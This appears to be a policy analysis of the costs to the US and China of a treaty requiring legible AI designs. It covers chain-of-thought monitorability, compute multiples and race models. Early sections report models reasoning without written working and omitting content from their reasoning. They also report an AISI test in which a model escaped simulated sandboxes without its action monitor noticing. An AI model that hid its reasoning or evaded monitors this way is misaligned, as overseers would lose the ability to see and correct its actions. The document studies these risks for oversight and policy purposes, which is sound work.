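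The latest models have moved quickly in that direction. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网. Astra's ability to solve long problems without written working came years ahead of at least one forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks to estimate how long a task, in human working time, Astra can complete in half of its attempts without writing any reasoning. The answer was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the full range is wide, from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

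The causes matter more for the tax than the size of the jump. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how each stage of building a model at OpenAI affects two abilities that make monitoring harder. The first is reasoning without writing anything down. This improves as pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, which means it predicts text better, and with some changes in architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the link with perplexity is consistent. The post also notes reports that Astra is a "looped" transformer, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word.

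Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable. If the same improvement also moves reasoning out of the text, a state that wants to keep the text informative may have to give up part of the improvement. This is the strongest reason to expect the tax to grow. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they call their two measures imperfect proxies.

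The second ability is control over what the reasoning text shows, and the findings on it are mixed. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that they became worse at it with more post-training and longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were also better than older ones at leaving out content that researchers explicitly told them to omit, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

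Inspectors could instead watch what a system does, but that has also become less reliable. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. It tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused the task in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the overall trend will reverse by itself.

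How quickly the tax grows depends on whether developers can restore readability without giving up capability. Suppose a treaty allows no more unwritten reasoning than models could do in spring 2026. If a cheap extra stage of training can meet this standard, τ stays roughly constant. If developers must use older, weaker pretraining, the legible system falls further behind every month that unrestricted pretraining advances. In the worst case, with no other way to improve performance, the penalty grows by a month every month. The actual growth rate is probably somewhere in between, since developers can also improve a model through reinforcement learning, better tools and better data.

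OpenAI's release of Astra hints at the size of the penalty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report losses of readability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The company understood the value of readable reasoning but still released a less readable model, presumably because it thought it would lose a good deal by holding the model back, although it may also have discovered the problem too late to change course.

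Pachocki has since proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures the same thing as perplexity. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. If two states adopted such limits, the penalty would be unusually easy to measure in months, because they would only need to work out when an unrestricted developer would have crossed the limit and how long the treaty delayed it. Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a state could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

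### The separate cost of reading

Someone also has to read what legible systems write, and in August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of its monitoring at 20%. That figure does not belong in τ or k, because monitoring checks a system without making it less capable. A state could incur this overhead even if its model were perfectly readable, and it would still bear the whole legibility tax if it banned monitoring.

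The two costs affect each other. OpenAI's 2025 experiments showed that monitors became more accurate with more computing, and that they gained more from it when they could see the chain of thought. A readable design therefore makes each unit of monitoring more productive. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about an answer, such as whether they had used a particular hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote in response. This helped most with models that had originally written little. It needs extra computing only in the cases an inspector wants to examine, so two states could use it for spot checks.

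The states could also divide the cost of reading, unlike a design penalty, which is a loss of capability that no other state can take over. An inspecting state could provide the monitors and pay for the computing without drawing on the other side's AI budget.

### Converting a multiple into months

A government will want to know how far a given penalty would set it back. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so the loss can be expressed as the time those gains take to make up for it. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is:

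delay in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

The formula calculates when the legible system will match today's unrestricted system. Matching it takes k times as much computing now but only k ÷ g^t times as much after t years, so the delay ends when g^t equals k. Applying this to a legibility tax is an illustration, not a published result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a k of 1.2 means a delay of 1.2 months, and a k of 2 means 4.6 months. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of k, even a system that needs 1,000 times as much computing is less than four years behind, provided that its efficiency improves as fast as everyone else's.

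| Compute multiple (k) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 12 | g = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months | 7.7 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months | 22 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 75 months | 46 months | 33 months | 23 months |

Faster progress shortens every delay. If a sixfold gain took six months instead of a year, which is 36-fold a year, each delay would be half as long. But rivals would also achieve more in each month, so the legible system would be just as far behind in capability as before.

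The delay stays constant as long as k does, unless the penalty also slows AI research and so compounds. A state with a constant k of 2, for example, would reach each new level 4.6 months late both this year and in five years. But k grows if legible designs improve more slowly than unrestricted ones. If legible systems improve fivefold a year and the rest improve sixfold, k rises by a fifth every year and the delay grows by 1.2 months.

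The sixfold estimate is for the computing needed to train a model to a given level, while the monitorability tax and the translator mainly add to the cost of running one. Running costs may fall at a different rate, so the conversion to months is rougher for these designs than for sparse networks, which cost more both to train and to run.

The formula also counts only gains in efficiency, but developers keep adding chips too. If computing budgets triple every year on top of a sixfold efficiency gain, total growth is 18-fold, and a k of 2 causes a delay of 2.9 months instead of 4.6. Leaving out the chips therefore makes the penalty look somewhat larger than it is for a state whose computing keeps expanding. This should not distort the result too badly, since according to Kaplan, better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability.

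A state can also offset the penalty by paying for more chips. With k times as much computing, a legible system can fully match its unrestricted rival, whereas waiting only brings it to a level the rival has already passed. But data centres take time to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest frontier facility so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale will take 12. If k is 2, a state without spare capacity would therefore need most of a year, or a few months at best, to add enough computing to offset the penalty. If k is 100, it could not offset the penalty this way, because no country can make its largest training runs 100 times larger at short notice.

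### The American lead and the break-even multiple

How much these delays matter to a government depends on the size of its lead. Finke, drawing on a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This is consistent with AISI's figure of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Seven months is a reasonable central value for AI in general, though it may be a little high if the gap has narrowed in other fields as it has in cyber. The real lead would be longer if American companies have stronger unreleased systems, and shorter if China has secret ones.

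The break-even multiple is the k at which a leader that used legible designs alone would fall level with an unrestricted laggard. It comes from the same formula in reverse:

break-even multiple = g^(lead in months ÷ 12)

With sixfold yearly gains, a seven-month lead corresponds to a multiple of about 2.8, a four-month lead to 1.8, and a ten-month lead to 4.5. A leader seven months ahead would fall behind if it had to use more than 2.8 times as much computing while the laggard ignored the treaty. If both sides used legible designs with the same k, both would reach each level later and the lead would stay at seven months.

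The designs with smaller penalties fall below this threshold. A translator that at most doubles the computing needed to run a model would use up no more than 4.6 of the seven months, even if the laggard faced no penalty. The smaller model that reasons for longer probably falls below the threshold too, as long as its penalty is still "small" outside OpenAI's tests. A fully sparse network is far above the threshold. It would need 100 times the computing, which would set the leader back 31 months and leave it two years behind an unrestricted laggard.

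In the running example, if the 20 points between leader and laggard represent seven months of steady progress, the 10 points that the leader loses to a 10% tax represent 3.5 months, which is equivalent to a k of about 1.7. The 10% placeholder is within the range of the designs with smaller penalties, but it is much too low for any design that would let an inspector follow a network's internal computation.

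Faster progress can raise the break-even multiple or leave it unchanged, depending on why the laggard is behind. Suppose the laggard learns each of the leader's methods after a fixed delay, for instance because it takes seven months to reproduce published models. Each month of lead then gives a larger capability advantage when progress speeds up. The break-even multiple rises to 4.3 at 12-fold yearly gains and to 8.1 at 36-fold gains, so the leader can accept a larger penalty.

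Suppose instead that the laggard is behind by a fixed factor, for instance because it has fewer or worse chips. If progress doubles in speed, the laggard's delay in reaching any given level falls from seven months to 3.5, and the break-even multiple remains 2.8. A leader that expects AI to speed up AI research should find out which kind of lead it has before deciding how large a penalty it can bear. With a lead in know-how, it could bear a larger penalty as progress accelerates, unless the laggard also learns to copy faster.

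## Which side loses more

An equal tax leaves the ratio between the two states unchanged, but the same treaty clause could easily cost one side more than the other. Let τL be the leader's tax rate and τF the laggard's. Then:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − τL) ÷ (1 − τF)

The lead shrinks if the leader's tax rate is higher and grows if the laggard's is higher. The table applies this to the running example. The last two columns use ψ = 0.5, meaning a state cares as much about the gap as about its own capability. All the figures are illustrations, not published results.

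| Rates (leader, laggard) | Capabilities | Ratio | Leader's chance, difference contest | Leader's value | Laggard's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100, 80 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 60 | 30 |
| 10%, 10% | 90, 72 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 54 | 27 |
| 20%, 5% | 80, 76 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 42 | 36 |
| 5%, 20% | 95, 64 | 1.48 | 0.96 | 63 | 16.5 |

With equal rates, both states are worse off than with no agreement, not counting what they learn from inspection. With unequal rates, the state with the lower rate gains an advantage. It could therefore want the treaty just because it hurts its rival, and the rival will suspect this motive.

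The imbalance can also be measured in months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a side with a compute multiple of 2 is delayed 3.4 months more than a side with a multiple of 1.2. A seven-month lead shrinks to 3.6 months if the leader has the higher multiple, and grows to 10.4 months if the laggard does.

### A shortage of chips

The cheaper legible designs mostly add to running costs, so they fall hardest on a state without spare chips.

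Suppose the leader has ten units of computing and needs six, while the laggard has one unit and uses all of it. If k is 1.5, the leader needs nine units and can still do all its work, but the laggard can do only two-thirds of its work. Measured by work lost, the same k gives a τL of zero and a τF of 33%. If the leader had been using all ten units, both states would lose a third of their work.

The laggard may still suffer more when neither side has spare chips. A state with a lot of computing can drop its least valuable tasks, which a state with little has probably dropped already. On a logarithmic scale of capability, if an equal k takes 10 points from each side, a leader at 100 loses 10% and a laggard at 80 loses 12.5%.

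The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

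China cannot quickly make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. New American rules will also restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and overseas data centres. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

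A legible design would add to demand where China's shortage of computing capacity is worst. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that China is short of advanced capacity because its AI systems process more and more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A model that writes out its reasoning at length uses more of them. But Liang also reports that some of China's less advanced chips sit idle because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and users. If China fixed these problems, it could perhaps run small, wordy models on the idle chips, which would make the penalty much smaller.

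The leader could also reduce the laggard's penalty by selling it more chips. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman prefers gradual arms control to a grand bargain and says conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile. The relief would also have a downside for the leader, because the laggard could use the chips for other purposes.

### Banned methods and stranded systems

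A treaty might instead ban the newest opaque methods, such as the looped architecture that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. This would hurt whichever state already has them. American developers probably have more to give up, although Chinese developers may have similar methods they have not announced.

If methods that only the leader uses account for half of its 20-point advantage, banning them lowers the leader from 100 to 90, a 10% loss, and leaves the laggard at 80. The laggard would probably have copied those methods in time, so it eventually loses something too. But if the leader would also have discovered the next opaque methods first, it keeps losing more than the laggard for as long as the ban lasts.

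A design mandate could also force companies to replace systems that people already use. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies therefore have much more business at risk, though a gradual transition would reduce the disruption. The treaty could exempt existing systems, but then some of the most capable opaque models would not be inspected.

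The required design may also suit one country's engineers better. Chinese developers would have to make it work on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which could be a handicap if the software is immature. But they have had a lot of practice at economising. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points to two DeepSeek models that matched leading American systems on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the training computing and budget. That experience might help them find a cheaper way to build legible systems.

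Neither advantage is certain enough for us to predict which state would gain. Each government would probably push for a definition of "legible" that its own systems already come close to meeting, and the other would have good reason to check what burden that definition would impose.

### Losing secrets through inspection

Disclosure is a separate loss from the tax, because it strengthens the laggard without weakening the leader's own systems. If the leader is at 100 and leaked methods raise the laggard from 80 to 90, the ratio between them falls from 1.25 to 1.11. An 11% tax on the leader alone would have the same effect on the ratio, but would also weaken the leader's economy and its defences against everyone else.

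An inspector who can trace a legible network's internal workings may learn how its makers designed it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that verification could also uncover previously unknown properties of a model and so advance a rival's capabilities.

Readable reasoning also creates a risk of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A treaty that gave Chinese inspectors copies of American models' reasoning could partly undo that crackdown. Inspectors could instead read the text on site without keeping copies, though they would still remember its ideas.

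The know-how behind AI systems is hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 ways it could leak. They note that some of the most important ideas are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much would leak under different rules. Its estimates accompany Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. It considers three regimes:

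- Total research transparency would make nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. About 67% of algorithmic progress would leak.
- Filtered transparency would keep research inside secure sites, where auditors from both countries could examine it. Researchers could come and go, and redacted reports could leave. About 47% would leak.
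- Algorithmic security would confine researchers and auditors to the sites and stop them from communicating with the outside world. About 14% would leak.

The estimates depend partly on what kind of progress developers make. A new architecture or a better training algorithm is easy to describe and copy. A huge library of training exercises or software tuned to particular hardware is much harder to take away. The AI Futures Project calls the figures very rough best guesses, says its members are not security experts, and invites specialists to make their own estimates. The regimes open up research much further than a treaty on legible designs would need to, so the two higher figures are probably too high for such a treaty.

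The next table shows what the estimates imply for a seven-month American lead if the lead shrinks in proportion to the methods that leak. That assumption is for illustration and is not part of the original estimates. The last column shows the result if 40% of new methods already reach the laggard without an agreement and the lead rests entirely on the other 60%.

| Regime | Share that leaks | Lead if it rests entirely on algorithms | Lead if half of it rests on algorithms | Lead if 40% already leaks |
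|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 3.9 months |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.7 months | 5.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 6.0 months | 6.5 months | 10 months |

The last column matters because a leader should count only the secrets it would lose because of the agreement. If its companies already leak a lot, filtered transparency shortens its lead by less than a month, and the strictest regime could lengthen its lead by improving security. But a leader could adopt strict security without a treaty, and confining researchers to a site would probably slow their work.

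Sources disagree about how much of the lead comes from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, while company-specific factors explain 14–18% of differences among models overall. If that also holds between countries, the leader could reveal most of its methods and keep most of its lead. But Kaplan, who credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress, says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. The study appeared in February and could not include those models, so a leader would be unwise to assume that its methods are worth little.

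The laggard also needs the means to use what it learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. China has the talent but is short of chips, so some methods are useless to it and those that save computing power are especially valuable.

Better inspection technology could reduce the loss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes ways to check compliance with rules on models, data and code while protecting company and state secrets, such as attaching analog sensors to AI chips to measure how much computing they do. The paper also lists open research problems, so negotiators could not yet rely on the whole system. These checks work best for simple facts, such as how much computing a training run used, whereas a person or trusted program has to read a model's reasoning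 to judge whether it is readable.

### What the laggard might want to hide

So far, the side with the better technology has more to lose from disclosure. But the laggard may have weaknesses it does not want its rival to see, such as reliance on smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

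A treaty would probably need to count chips to rule out undeclared systems. China would then have to choose between declaring the smuggled chips and hiding them. If it declared them, the United States could trace the suppliers and close the smuggling routes. If it hid them, it would break the treaty from the first day, even if it had no plans to build a forbidden system. An amnesty for existing chips could solve part of this problem.

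Inspection could also help the United States aim its export controls, because inspectors might see which parts in Chinese data centres are hardest to replace. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. Inspection could expose American secrets too, such as how the United States protects its data centres, but the United States depends less on supplies that its rival can cut off.

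Friedman adds a political reason for China to refuse. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system they control to an agreement that exposes sensitive research and limits the Communist Party's discretion. Friedman also thinks China is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work, and warns that either side could use inspections to gather intelligence.

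Unlike Friedman, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that an enforced tie would benefit China because it is currently losing the race. This is plausible if Chinese leaders care mainly about their position relative to the United States. Friedman's argument is stronger if they care more about secrecy and control at home. In that case, even a treaty that hurts the United States far more than China might not appeal to them.

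### States outside the agreement

A third state that does not sign keeps its full capability and gains on both signatories. The laggard is in more danger of being overtaken because its lead over the outsider is smaller. Under a 10% tax, for example, an outsider with a capability of 75 stays behind the leader but overtakes the laggard, which falls from 80 to 72.

The real margin appears to be larger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Two states that adopted legible designs would keep moving forward, so an outsider would catch up only if the penalty exceeded their lead.

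Suppose the outsider is 24 months behind the leader and 17 months behind the laggard, and that unrestricted systems become six times as efficient each year.

| Compute multiple for both signatories | Leader's margin over the outsider | Laggard's margin over the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 24 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 9 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 7 months behind | 14 months behind |

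The outsider would overtake the laggard once k passed about 13, and the leader once k passed 36. So two states could require readable reasoning or translated answers for a while without much help from anyone else, but they could not do the same for fully traceable networks. The margin would shrink if k grew over time, or if AI companies and researchers moved abroad to escape the rules.

Computing capacity is also concentrated in the United States and China. By Epoch AI's figures, other countries have about 18% of recent AI capacity. That is more than China has, but it is divided among many countries, and some of it may belong to American companies. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database of notable models shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no other country can do much with AI.

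That may underestimate other countries' influence. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Some make the chips and machinery that both signatories need. They could slow an agreement or demand a share of its benefits without building a frontier model.

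If the signatories publish their research, outsiders get the methods without taking on the legibility tax. The AI Futures Project sees this partly as a benefit, because it makes it harder for one company or country to dominate. But the two signatories would also be strengthening rivals that disclose nothing, through an agreement meant to reveal their systems to each other. An inspection system that shares findings only between the signatories would limit this loss.

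### Comparing the causes

A treaty that requires models to write more would probably hurt the laggard more, while a ban on opaque methods or a requirement to share research would probably hurt the leader more. Negotiators could combine these terms to even out the burden, but the evidence is too weak to set precise rates.

| Cause | Who loses more | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More computing each time a system runs | Laggard | Strong on the difference in chips; weak on the tax rates that follow from it |
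| Ban on the newest opaque methods | Probably the leader | Moderate for American models; little is known about Chinese ones |
| Replacing systems already in use | Leader | Weak; it rests mainly on the difference in revenue |
| A design that suits one side's engineers | Could be either | Speculative |
| Disclosure of algorithms | Leader | Strong that methods leak easily; weak on how much an agreement would add |
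| Exposure of weaknesses | Probably the laggard | Moderate on smuggled chips and supply risks; weak on how China would weigh them |
| Unrestricted states outside the agreement | Both, with the laggard overtaken first | The arithmetic is simple, but the outsiders' distance is a rough estimate |

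## What each side would do without an agreement

The running example may be too pessimistic in assuming that both states build the most capable systems they can if talks fail. A state can give up some speed for safety on its own, and a comfortable lead makes this easier. Several formal models of technology races predict how much safety each side would choose. None covers legibility, so applying them means treating a legible design as a safety measure that slows a state down.

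### How far legibility counts as safety

In race models, safety slows a state down and lowers the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. The legibility tax is also a loss of speed, and legibility lowers at least one shared risk, that an AI agent will act against its own government's wishes. Operators who can read an agent's reasoning have a better chance of stopping it before it causes an international incident.

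Legibility also differs from safety in that a readable system can still cause a disaster if nobody reads its output or acts on it. A state that only wants to avoid accidents needs designs its own engineers can follow, but it has no reason to show them to a rival's inspectors. The legibility these models predict is therefore internal. It would give the laggard some protection from the leader's accidents, but no information about the leader's intentions. Unlike most safety measures, inspection by a rival also reveals how capable a system is, which can change how both sides behave.

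### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, meaning a team considers a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster.

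Suppose both sides know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. A win on those terms is worth less than s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard gives up once the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the leader can afford a safety level of:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

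In this model, full safety lowers capability by one unit, so Δ is the lead as a fraction of that reduction. If full legibility would delay a state by 15 months and the leader is seven months ahead, Δ is about 0.45. The next table applies the formula to the delays that follow from sixfold yearly gains in efficiency. The table is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that states can adopt legibility in any amount.

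| Compute multiple for full legibility | Delay | Share adopted with a 7-month lead (e = 1) | 7-month lead (e = 0.5) | 2-month lead (e = 1) | 2-month lead (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 months | 100% | 100% | 43% | 86% |
| 10 | 15 months | 45% | 91% | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 31 months | 23% | 45% | 6% | 13% |

A seven-month lead is enough to absorb the delay from the less demanding designs, such as translated answers, even when hostility is at its highest. It covers less than half the delay from a fully traceable network. At exact parity, the leader would adopt no design, however short the delay, unless it were completely indifferent to losing.

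At e = 1, a leader will give up at most its whole lead. For a lead of seven months, this corresponds to a break-even multiple of 2.8. At e = 0.5, it will give up as much as twice its lead, or 14 months, which corresponds to a multiple of about 8. The leader can do this because the laggard also fears a disaster and slows down.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when nature assigns each team a random capability between 0 and μ. Take two teams and set μ to 1, so that the largest possible lead just pays for full safety at e = 1. Their formulas then give these risks:

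| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and more competitors usually raise it. With five teams, public capabilities and e = 1, the risk is 83%.

Companies build most advanced AI, and an American company's closest competitor may be another American company. A seven-month national lead over China does not protect a company that is only weeks ahead of a domestic rival. That pressure may help explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its less readable reasoning. A government could ease the pressure by requiring all its companies to use the same legible designs, so that the national lead would matter more than the gaps between them.

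### What changes enmity

In these models, e reflects more than dislike. It depends on how much a state loses when its rival wins, and on how bad a disaster would be in comparison. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separate the two. They set the value of a safe win at 1, call the winner's advantage W, and let the cost of losing control of AI, C, exceed any gain from winning. On Armstrong's scale, their payoffs correspond to:

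e = W ÷ (1 + C)

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is no worse than losing (C = 0), e is 1. If a catastrophe is as far below losing as losing is below winning (C = 1), e falls to 0.5, and the delay a leader will accept doubles. A government that becomes more worried about losing control of AI should therefore adopt more legibility, even if it trusts its rival no more than before.

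A smaller prize has a similar effect. Bova and colleagues study companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If every company values the donations as highly as its own profits, a promise to donate half the prize halves e. States would find it very hard to give away half of a military advantage, but they could share some of the economic gains.

### When the laggard gambles

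When capabilities are public in Armstrong's model, the leader always wins, so the laggard matters only as a threat. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) gives the laggard a chance of winning. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology, and their knowledge has three levels. Each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period, so the laggard may catch up. At the top level, a state can use the technology without risk. At the lower two levels, it can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the middle level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

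What the laggard does depends on hostility and on how likely its less advanced technology is to work:

- If hostility is very low or basic technology rarely works, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology. An early attempt is unlikely to win and losing isn't bad enough to justify the risk.
- If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits unless it catches up. Its best version is dangerous because it doesn't understand it well. Once level, both states use the weaker version, so the overall risk rises when the laggard catches up.
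- If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on its best version because it has little other chance of winning. The leader may then take more risks as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The overall risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

A simple calculation shows why both states wait in the first case. Two equal states each expect to lose half the time, so waiting gives each an expected loss of e ÷ 2. An early attempt with probability L of ending the race reduces that loss by L × e ÷ 2 but carries some risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues use a 1% risk for the cautious version in one example. At that risk, if L is one in eight, waiting is better until e exceeds 0.16. That threshold is low, so two serious rivals would probably not both wait.

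China is only months behind the United States, which makes it a capable laggard. Whether it would gamble on opaque designs depends mostly on how its leaders see an American victory. If they thought the outcome would be tolerable, they might keep readable designs and try to catch up safely. If they expected permanent subordination, they would have reason to use any opaque method that improved their chances. Stafford and colleagues analyse the least risky equilibrium whenever there are several, so real rivals could take more risk than the model predicts.

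In the model, partial improvements in safety can also increase the overall danger. With one state ahead and e at 0.3, both states use their most powerful systems if the risk of disaster per use is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20%, the leader waits too. A safety measure that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to start using systems they had been avoiding. Better monitoring could have this effect if it encouraged governments to give AI agents more dangerous work. The problem is smaller at high hostility, since states may use their most powerful systems anyway.

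Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The stronger finding was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The researchers looked for both patterns after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from governments.

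*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar division of roles between two AI companies. In one pattern, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. Such a leader would repeatedly give up lead time for safety without getting any restraint from the follower in return.

### Decisive races and revealed capabilities

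In Armstrong's model, the side with the higher score wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a contest function in which each side's chance of winning depends on the gap between their scores, so the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. A parameter m measures how decisive the race is. When capabilities are public and m is very large, the model gives the same safety levels as Armstrong's. When m is small, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety.

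The difference is largest when the rivals are close. The assumptions of the model that includes luck imply that two equal states that know each other's capability will each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × e), capped at 1. At e = 1, that is 20% if m is 10, 40% if m is 5, and full safety if m is 2 or less. Luck therefore preserves some safety between equal rivals, and it also makes a lead matter less. With m = 5 and e = 1, a lead worth a fifth of the cost of full safety raises the leader's choice from 40% to only 48% and lowers the laggard's to 34%. In Armstrong's model, the leader chooses 20% and the laggard chooses zero. These figures are worked examples, not published results.

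Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clearer, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Allies were much more confident that a bomb would work, and secrecy and spending grew.

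In their model, revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Two states may compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, or sharply reduce safety to win if they discover they are close. In a simulation with e at 0.9, public capabilities were more dangerous than private ones when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below.

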